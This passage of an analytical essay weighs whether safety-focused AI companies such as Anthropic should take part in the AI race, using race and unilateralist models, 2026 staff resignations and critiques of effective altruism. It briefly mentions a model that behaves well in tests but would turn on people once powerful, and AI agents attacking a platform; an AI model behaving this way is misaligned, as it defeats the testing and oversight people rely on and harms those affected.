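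This answer is sound if the other developers are as determined as Karnofsky thinks, but the support for Amodei's proposal suggests that some might prefer mutual restraint. Karnofsky's thought experiment is also set in 2025, when rich companies were already racing, so it doesn't settle whether the same sort of people should have founded OpenAI in 2015 or Anthropic in 2021, when fewer rivals could have replaced them.

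The size of A also depends on how useful an extra year would be. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. If so, any acceleration in Anthropic's early years did little harm. But a developer that brings all later progress forward by a year also brings forward the most dangerous stage, and governments have a year less to prepare for it. Amodei's argument is also hard to reconcile with *Core views*, in which Anthropic said in March 2023 that it already needed frontier models for vital safety research. Both can be right only if that early research was mainly preparation for studying stronger models.

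### How far influence reaches

There is some evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links the capabilities of its models to the safeguards it says it will apply. Time's *Inside Anthropic* noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar policies after Anthropic published its own. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. But having similar policies doesn't prove that the rivals behave similarly, and they might have written them anyway under pressure from governments.

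Competition also works best on faults that people can see. When a chatbot misbehaves, customers complain and its developer hurries to fix it. But customers can't detect the problem in a model that behaves well in tests but would turn on people once it had enough power, just as people couldn't see the arsenic in Bangladesh's wells. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, found *Core views* unpersuasive partly because it doesn't explain why other companies would take up Anthropic's safety work, or how Anthropic would resist its own incentives to accelerate. Karnofsky answers that rivals will adopt measures that take little money or effort. That is plausible, but it means that influence alone won't spread the more demanding ones.

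*Don't rely on a race to the top* adds that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer is safe enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four developers each have a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 15 per cent chance, all independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 28 per cent. If the first four eliminated their own risk, the chance would fall to 15 per cent, which is a large improvement but still a terrible risk. Karnofsky replies that partial adoption might protect everyone, because the responsible companies' AI systems could detect and counter rogue ones. He also accepts that AI can't become truly low-risk without government policy.

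Safety researchers may need access to frontier models but not need to build them. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. If other developers did the same, researchers could study the most capable models without starting a company to train more of them. But developers would have to grant that access, and Anthropic also argues that quickly putting new safety methods into real systems requires experience inside a company.

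### Tallinn's reply to his critics

Jaan Tallinn backed DeepMind and Anthropic "to displace money that doesn't care", he told Semafor in 2023 (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*). By then, he thought the plan had failed because even conscientious companies were moving too fast. He had been ambivalent about Anthropic from the start because a new competitor meant "proliferation".

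Tallinn has since answered critics who ask why he invests in something he fears. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic without him, because prominent founders have no trouble raising money. He also expects his AI shares to be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks the world will most need his donations.

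This reply depends on his money being replaceable, which undercuts his earlier hope. If other investors would have invested instead, his stake added little to the acceleration, but it probably gave him little power over the company either. The main benefit is then the money, which could be substantial. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports, in Russian, that the stake has made him a billionaire.

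Tallinn concedes that his investment may have signalled approval, and that he may not be able to sell his shares in time if AI becomes dangerous very soon. He also accepts that the criticism is fair if investors should consider what would happen were everyone like them to do the same. But he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, instead turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. He doesn't regret it, even though a questioner estimated that he had missed a 350-fold return, partly because he finds it hard to identify safety projects that he trusts to do more good than harm. If he is right, Tallinn's policy does less good than the size of Tallinn's fortune suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor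 in Anthropic, said he had invested "to promote safety" but was worried about the pace of AI as the company went public, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

### Can "someone worse would do it" justify anything?

Bernard Williams described the problem in 1973 with the example of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but badly needs work. A colleague offers him a job researching them. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only the consequences matter, George should probably accept. Williams thought this answer ignored George's integrity, because it treated his deepest commitments as just one more item to weigh.

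George could at least do some good by working slowly, but a careful AI company has to keep up with its rivals to stay influential, so it can't work slowly for long.

An arms dealer can also say that someone worse would make the sale. This excuse has some force when someone else really would step in about as soon and would clearly do more harm. It applies better to a person who takes an existing job than to one who founds a company, because a new company may add a competitor without removing one. Carlsmith's example of a bad version is that other people will build AI anyway, "and I want to be part of the action".

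Developers also disagree about who is worse. OpenAI's founders meant it to be the responsible laboratory, but *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows now consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

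Defenders can reply that if a careful developer would lower the risk, people who stay out to avoid complicity leave everyone else in more danger. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The sum implies that a company should reconsider earlier, once competition has made it no safer than the rivals it displaces. At that point D is zero, and only the company's influence can make up for the acceleration. The company's own staff are best placed to notice this, but their salaries and shares depend on carrying on.

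## The case that competition defeats good intentions

The argument for taking part works only if a careful company stays more careful than its rivals. Others doubt that any company can do this for long, whoever runs it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, told a summit in Copenhagen in 2026 that companies race "even when they're led by people with goodwill", because a company that doesn't keep up will disappear (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*).

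On this view, the founders' character has little effect on the results, because anyone who acts on good intentions is at a competitive disadvantage, even if nobody is greedy or dishonest. People who worried about AI early on knew the problem well. In 2013, two years before OpenAI's launch, three of them built a mathematical model of it for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

### A race in which nobody wants a disaster

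Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

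Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes the disaster. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility toward rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, µ, determines how much skill counts. When µ is small, the teams are close in skill, so a team can easily get ahead by cutting precautions.

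In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose all the teams have the same level of safety and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it s × e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and those wins are now more dangerous by ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

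(ε/µ) × s × e = ε/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise they settle at a safety level of µ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own safety alone. All the teams would be better off if they raised their safety together.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose s = 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. Halving the hostility removes the danger with two teams, but only reduces the chance to 60 per cent with five.

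Armstrong and colleagues also consider what happens when teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
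| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to have any chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the leader worries that the team in second place could overtake it by cutting precautions. The leader therefore cuts its own until overtaking isn't worth the risk. This happens at s = Δ/e, where s is the leader's level of precaution, Δ is its lead and e is the hostility between teams. A fully hostile leader (e = 1) that is ahead by 0.2 runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

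Adding teams nearly always increases the danger, except when skill counts for a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, with µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

"Hostility" is a misleading word for e, since a team may have admirable reasons for wanting to win, such as fear that a rival would use AI to seize power. A team that considers itself more careful than the others also has a reason to take fewer precautions, although the paper doesn't discuss this case. Suppose it rates its own safety at 0.9 and a rival's at 0.6, and doesn't otherwise care who wins. It then values its own victory 0.3 more than the rival's, the same incentive it would have with e = 1/3 against an equally careful rival. If every team thinks this way, their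 concern about safety leads them all to take less care.

### The most optimistic actor

Well-meaning people can also do harm without racing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want only the common good and could each take some step alone. Suppose the step is harmful, and each of five people has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five refrain is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent. With 20 people, it rises to 88 per cent. For N people who each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

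The value of p depends on how bad the step is. If people's errors in estimating its value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, each person has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the step worthwhile. With four such people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent.

One example in the paper by Bostrom and colleagues is the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might cause an explosive chain reaction. He told nobody until war broke out and he began to fear that Germany was working on a bomb. He then confided in other physicists, which, according to the paper, set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. He had started because someone worse might build the bomb first, and the same worry about AI is the usual reason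 for founding a safety-minded AI company.

The formula assumes that people judge independently, that one person's action is enough, and that the result is the same whoever acts. AI developers fit these assumptions only roughly. Their founders knew each other and read the same books, so their errors are probably correlated. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the chance that anyone goes ahead would fall back to 10 per cent, but then all five would make the mistake together. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars from investors, so no developer does it entirely alone. Publishing a model for anyone to download fits the second assumption better. Defenders of safety-minded developers reject the third, because they think it matters a great deal who builds the technology.

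Someone who might be in this position can correct for it by asking how good the step would seem if everyone else had considered it and declined. In one of the paper's examples, where errors have a standard deviation of 1, each of two people should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as afflicting all agents. The group can also vote or defer to a law. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

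But such deference would also have stopped some admirable people. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that the vote could include outsiders.

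The same arithmetic applies in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent and any one party can block it. Suppose an agreement to slow AI development needs five companies to sign, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is a bad idea. The agreement then fails 41 per cent of the time, even though all five companies mean well.

### Who stays, and what they come to believe

Both models represent a company as a single person with fixed aims. In real companies, employees come and go, so a company's aims can change even if no employee changes their mind. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees care enough about safety to resign over it, and a third of those still there leave after each of four compromises. About six of the 30 are left after the fourth, and the company has replaced the others with people who knew about the compromises when they applied.

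Anthropic began with such a departure, when worried people left OpenAI. It has since grown to more than 5,000 employees, and Nolan reports, citing three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, that it has sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. This account is suggestive, but growth alone could dilute a culture. AI researchers also change jobs often and for many reasons, so a resignation is evidence of selection only if we know why the person left.

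Those who stay may change their minds for reasons they don't notice. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He calls this "motivated reasoning" and says he believed what he needed to believe to continue. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would deal with it in time, but he could no longer believe this after ChatGPT's release in 2022.

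Psychologists have found the same tendency in experiments. In 1987 Ziva Kunda asked students to read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, whom the article didn't threaten.

An experiment that Linda Babcock and colleagues published in 1995 is closer to an employee's situation. They gave pairs of students the papers from a real lawsuit over a road accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. The students also guessed what the judge had awarded, and earned a bonus if they were nearly right. When they knew their side before reading the papers, the plaintiffs guessed much higher sums than the defendants, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned their side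 only after reading. The bonus gave them a reason to be accurate, so they had apparently convinced themselves of their own side's case as they read the evidence. Someone who joins an AI company and then studies the risks of its models is in a similar position to the students who knew their side before reading.

Kunda argued in a 1990 review that people can believe what they want only if they can find reasons that a neutral observer would find respectable. Such reasons are easy to find about AI because nobody can measure the risk and clever people disagree about it. But these experiments involved students and small stakes. They make it likely that motivated reasoning affects AI companies, though they don't show how much, and Bengio's account is a single case, recalled from memory. The same bias can affect critics whose careers depend on AI being dangerous.

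### The resignations of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

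This is almost exactly the situation in which concern for safety makes every team less safe. Coxon called it a "hubristic gamble" and said that only someone extraordinarily confident there was no better way should take it. He thought the race could be stopped, and was optimistic about agreements between American companies, especially after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. But he feared a global race, and thought preventing one might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

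Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10 per cent over the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superhuman system obedient, though he thought the risk from current models was low. Hubinger stayed and Coxon left, so they must have disagreed about something other than whether the risk was real.

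Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, gives a similar account in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He had resigned two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Many of his former colleagues, he says, feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

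In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who has long favoured building machines with human-level intelligence, argues that Coxon wasn't an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his own work. He sees the resignation as part of an organised media strategy by the effective altruism movement, which had long advised young people to join AI companies and change them from within. In 2021 Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. The following year, by one account, he received a scholarship of about $20,000 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

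He admits that the exact sum is "online gossip" and that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Coxon's history and the timing don't prove that anyone planned the publicity with him. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, also reports that Coxon gave up shares by leaving two months before they would have vested.

If Goertzel is right about the background, the resignation is weaker evidence that seeing the technology up close frightens people, because Coxon was probably frightened already. But it is better evidence about the plan of changing companies from within, since Coxon may have joined the industry with that plan and concluded after three years that it wasn't working. In November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI.

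### Does it follow that people should leave?

On 8 October, Bengio wrote to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, telling them that if they truly put safety first, it was time to leave the frontier companies. He said he wasn't judging those who stay, since they have more information and resources than the public and can use them for good. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the claim that the United States must win before China, and each American company's claim that only it would use the technology morally, arguing that none of them can build it safely. Two weeks before the letter, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he had said that the companies admit catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions.

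Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. He runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter invites people to join such efforts. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. It has no shareholders, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs funders and staff.

The theory that structure decides everything gives individuals little reason to leave. If a company would behave the same whoever worked there, it would behave the same after they left. Resignations would even speed up the selection of staff who will accept each compromise. One researcher who leaves quietly therefore achieves little, unless he was doing harm that his replacement won't.

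Bengio's advice makes more sense as a call for many people to leave together, because experienced researchers are scarce and a company can't replace hundreds of them quickly. Leaving may also help by changing what outsiders know or do. Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people within a day, according to Goertzel, and Benton left to help independent evaluators inspect the companies. But some concerned people have to stay so that outsiders can learn what is happening. Whether someone should leave probably depends on their job. Someone in pretraining directly advances capability, while a safety researcher who can publish inconvenient results might do more good by staying.

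Coxon told TIME that his colleagues were almost resigned to the race. They tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought everything might spiral out of control. Their fatalism is partly self-fulfilling, like the rumour in Merton's bank run.

### What identical players leave out

In the race model, every team has the same aims and chooses only its own safety level. Because the teams don't differ in character, the model can't show that character makes no difference. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal hostility as a possible refinement but don't pursue it. Their assumptions are enough to work out some simple cases, again with µ = 1 and no team knowing its own or any other team's capabilities.

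If two teams are fully hostile to each other, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team instead doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, it takes full precautions. Its rival, under less pressure, raises its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to 12 per cent. Good intentions greatly reduce the risk here, partly because they change how the other team behaves.

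With five teams, the same replacement reduces the chance of disaster only from 80 to 76 per cent. The well-meaning team lowers its own safety to 0.4, because it expects its rivals to be more dangerous still. If it joins four hostile teams instead of replacing one of them, the chance of disaster rises from 75 to 76 per cent. These figures depend on the model being sound, but they suggest that the founders' character could have mattered much more when one or two companies led the field than it does in a crowded race, and that a well-meaning company can add to the danger by entering.

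A big lead also helps. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with e = 0.5 can take full precautions once it is ahead by 0.5. This supports the argument that careful developers should try to lead, but only if they can get well ahead and then use the lead to work on safety. Several careful companies can't all do this at once, and while they compete for first place, none of them has much of a lead.

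Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could improve on this equilibrium by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging and making agreements. If five fully hostile teams merged into two, the chance of disaster in the simplest version of their model would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. The microbiologists' moratorium shows that competing scientists within one professional community can sometimes stop together. Bengio's letter cites a less encouraging case involving rival governments, the American plan of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year.

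A commenter on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, suggested adding a government regulator. A regulator would change the result more than any single team could. If a law required every team to reach a safety level of 0.9, each of the five would choose exactly 0.9, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 10 per cent. No team would lose its place, because all would slow down equally. Regulating real AI would be harder, because regulators would have to find a way to measure safety, which is just a number in the model, and to stop developers from moving abroad.

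Benton wants companies to report how fast their models are improving and to let outsiders assess their safety. In the race model, knowledge of capabilities can add to the danger. Companies already have a fair idea of their own capabilities, however, so the first proposal should be judged by comparing teams that know only their own with teams that know everyone's. With two teams, moderate hostility and µ = 1, full disclosure lowers the chance of disaster from 56 to 42 per cent. When skill counts for more, disclosure can raise the chance instead. Assessing safety is separate from disclosing capabilities, and no safety rule could work without it.

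Benton adds that American companies that agreed to hold back could violate antitrust law, so even willing companies need legal protection from governments. Competition may prevent a developer with good intentions from being much more cautious than its rivals, but the developer can still lobby for rules that would make everyone more careful. Its lobbying is therefore a better test of its intentions than the size of its safety team, because even a company without good intentions might fund safety work that didn't delay a product.

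## Philosophical objections to effective altruism's methods

Competition may make any careful developer less careful, whatever its founders believe. Other critics blame the beliefs themselves, arguing that effective altruism's way of deciding what to do leads sincere people to choose the wrong problems or to pursue the right ones recklessly. Most of these objections began as arguments about charity, and some apply to AI much better than others.

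### Politics and the bias towards measurement

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, describes how MacAskill advised an Oxford student who was thinking of going into politics. He put the odds that someone like her would become an MP at one in thirty, estimated the resources an MP controls, and valued her candidacy at £8 million, which was enough to justify the career. Srinivasan argues that the same method can't be used to assess an anti-capitalist revolutionary, because nobody can put a probability or a price on an unrecognisably different world. In practice, the method therefore favours causes that leave existing institutions alone. She thought the movement studied power only "to better align itself with it".

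Srinivasan didn't claim that effective altruists have to be conservative, since their principles would let them support a revolution if it did the most good. She admitted that halfway through reading the book she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity it recommends that gives cash to poor households.

Alice Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, extends the criticism to the movement's work on animals, where she sees "measurability bias". In 2019 the ratings group Animal Charity Evaluators gave high marks to eight farm-animal organisations, six of which worked mainly to improve conditions within industrial farming. Crary accepts that such reforms reduce suffering and might even hasten the industry's end, but she fears they could also help it survive. The campaign for cage-free eggs, Karnofsky's model for spreading AI safety measures, seeks a reform of this kind. Cheap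 safety measures could likewise make AI companies more acceptable to the public without slowing the race between them.

Crary also has a deeper objection, which better measurement wouldn't answer. She follows the philosopher Philippa Foot, who thought benevolence was one virtue among several. Sometimes we should promote other people's welfare, and sometimes we should do something else, such as act justly by giving people what we owe them. When justice requires one act and a different act would produce more welfare, Crary denies that the just act leads to a morally worse result. On this view, there is no single scale for judging which charity does the "most good".

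The usual reply to the political objection comes from Berkey's *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017). Critics might mean that political reform would do more good than bednets, in which case effective altruists should agree and fund the reform if the evidence supports the claim. Or critics might mean that people should work for reform even when it has little chance of success and they could certainly help someone in another way. This view conflicts with effective altruism, but Berkey finds it implausible. He adds that reform takes so long that it would mostly help people other than those who are poor today. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he compared the critics to someone who wants a doctor to protest against a war instead of treating a wounded soldier.

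Berkey's reply works against Srinivasan, who had already conceded most of it. It works less well against Crary, because it assumes we can compare how much good different acts do. But Crary's view makes some simple choices difficult. For example, if two charities cure the same kind of blindness and one cures ten times as many people for the same money, a donor hardly needs a universal scale of value to choose between them.

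Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, advises critics to examine the movement's working assumptions rather than its core principles. One assumption is that extra money does less good as a cause receives more of it (diminishing returns). This may not be true of political campaigns, since many achieve nothing until they are large enough to win.

The charge of measurability bias doesn't fit the movement's AI work, because a reduction in the risk from future machines is very hard to measure. Srinivasan's complaint about power fits much better, because Open Philanthropy responded to the danger it saw in OpenAI's technology by paying for a partnership with the company and a seat on its board.

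### Side effects and the people who bear them

Wenar (2024), a Stanford philosopher, suggests in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* asking effective altruists "how many people they've killed". His point is that aid harms some people as well as helping others, and that the movement tells donors about the lives they save without being equally frank about the harm. Crary (2024) draws on him to argue that aid experts knew long before effective altruism that a successful randomised trial doesn't guarantee success in real life. A trial measures only the outcomes that researchers thought of, in the places where they ran it. Similarly, UNICEF's wells in Bangladesh passed the standard water tests, which didn't check for arsenic.

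The philosopher Richard Chappell replied the same year, in *Anti-Philanthropic Misdirection*, that Wenar describes harms without showing that they outweigh the benefits. Someone who listed a vaccine's side effects but left out the disease it prevents would mislead people even if every item were true. MacAskill estimated in 2015 that bednets against malaria save a life for about $3,400, so $1 million would save about 294 lives. If the programme also caused ten deaths, it would still save a net 284 lives. Readers who stopped giving because of Wenar would then cause deaths too.

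Chappell is right that a programme's harms must be weighed against its benefits. But Wenar also objects that the people affected have no control over the programme, and showing that the benefits are larger doesn't address that objection. Families bereaved by a foreign charity's programme, for example, can't vote the charity out. Cash grants partly solve this problem because the recipients decide what they need, and Berkey accepts that worries about paternalism may be a reason to prefer them.

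This objection is mostly to the conduct of aid organisations, and good ones can answer much of it by looking for side effects and listening to the people they serve. Accountability is a bigger problem in AI, because people can't decline the risk as a villager might decline a bednet. Voters could turn the movement down when it entered electoral politics. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) recounts that a political committee set up by Sam Bankman-Fried spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, in his run for Congress in Oregon. Flynn lost the primary, but the public has no such vote on whether a company trains its next model.

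### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Srinivasan also attacked the reasoning that took effective altruists from malaria to AI. Her example comes from Nick Bostrom, who estimated that 10^52 people could live in the future if humanity settles other star systems and learns to run human minds on computers. Suppose this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that a project lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10^−20. The expected number of lives it saves is:

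10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30

By this calculation, reducing the risk of extinction by 10^−20 is 10^21 times as good as saving a billion people alive today. (Srinivasan gives a much smaller multiple, a hundred billion, but the problem is the same.) Almost any project that claims to help prevent extinction would therefore rank above any project that helps people now. Nobody could detect such a small change in risk, or even tell whether the project had increased the risk instead.

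David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the method of multiplying probabilities by stakes but thinks longtermists have done the sum wrongly. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he starts with a simple model in which every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and every century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

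If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last long. Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and the expected later ones. The gain is therefore:

f × r × v/r = f × v

In this model, the value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it by a tenth is worth a tenth of one century's value, and eliminating it is worth one century's value. Preventing extinction is therefore not astronomically valuable in the model, although people who think extinction is likely usually conclude that it is. With a 20 per cent risk every century, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is about 10^−97, which more than offsets a population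 of 10^52.

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad adds that some longtermist calculations implicitly assume a very safe future. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting another billion years, existential risk would have to average less than about one in 14 million per century. Making the next few decades safer cannot by itself keep the average that low.

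Longtermists usually answer that we live in a "time of perils", when new technology makes the risk unusually high, and that the risk will fall sharply if humanity gets through it. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and one in 10,000 in each later century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about 10,000 more. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, or two percentage points, therefore gains about 200 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20 per cent. Even someone who gives this view only a 1 per cent chance of being true should expect a gain of about two centuries.

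Thorstad asks why anyone should believe the risk will fall so far and stay there. Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid but probably not from a hostile AI. A benevolent superintelligence might protect them from nearly everything, but he doubts the arguments that AI will rapidly improve itself to that level. Those doubts now look weaker. Anthropic said publicly that Claude was writing over 90 per cent of the company's codebase by September 2026 and speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). But rapid progress in AI makes the present more dangerous, and it doesn't show that the distant future will be safe.

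Other philosophers defend the multiplication itself. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. This looks like a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 50,000 trades, he has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Anyone who thinks he has made a mistake must say which trade he should have refused, and any answer seems arbitrary. Berkey points out that supporters of radical political change also gamble on a small chance of an enormous benefit, so they can't easily object to the principle.

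Thorstad's criticism is powerful against longtermism, but not against concern about AI for the sake of people already alive. Hubinger estimates the risk of extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, which would mean at least 800 million expected deaths. If $1 billion of safety work lowered that risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. That is less than MacAskill's figure for bednets, even without counting anyone unborn. But the hundredth of a percentage point is a guess, and the work would raise the risk if it mainly helped companies to build dangerous systems sooner.

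### FTX and harm for the greater good

If only the total amount of good matters, it might be right to cheat or steal when the proceeds do enough good. Critics of utilitarianism had raised this objection for generations before there was an example of such conduct within effective altruism.

Sam Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT when MacAskill told him about "earning to give", taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. He became a trader, founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and launched FTX two years later. In February 2022 he announced the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year, much of it to reduce existential risk. Beckstead ran it and MacAskill advised it. That November FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money and found that about $8 billion was missing, because Alameda had been using their deposits. A jury convicted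 Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Bankman-Fried had said publicly that he would maximise expected value even at the risk of destroying the world. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, and he was willing to play it repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by 22 per cent, but the chance that the world survives all ten is about 0.1 per cent.

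Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Sam Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into utilitarianism. In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, Wenar argues that earning to give led to FTX's lack of controls, because someone who thinks every moment should be "optimized for profit" won't spend money on auditors or a chief financial officer.

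Effective altruists reply that even before the collapse, their own texts forbade what he did. 80,000 Hours advised that in nearly all cases people should not take seriously harmful jobs for the sake of a greater good. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before FTX failed, MacAskill wrote that the ends don't always justify the means. In September 2022 Karnofsky warned that maximising anything is dangerous and that the movement needed constant doses of moderation.

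Srinivasan reports that MacAskill used to consider a banker's harmful effects morally irrelevant, since another banker would have caused them anyway. In a 2014 paper, he compared a philanthropic banker to Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis while saving 1,200 Jews. By 2015 he had retreated from this view, partly because an extra applicant probably does increase the number of bankers.

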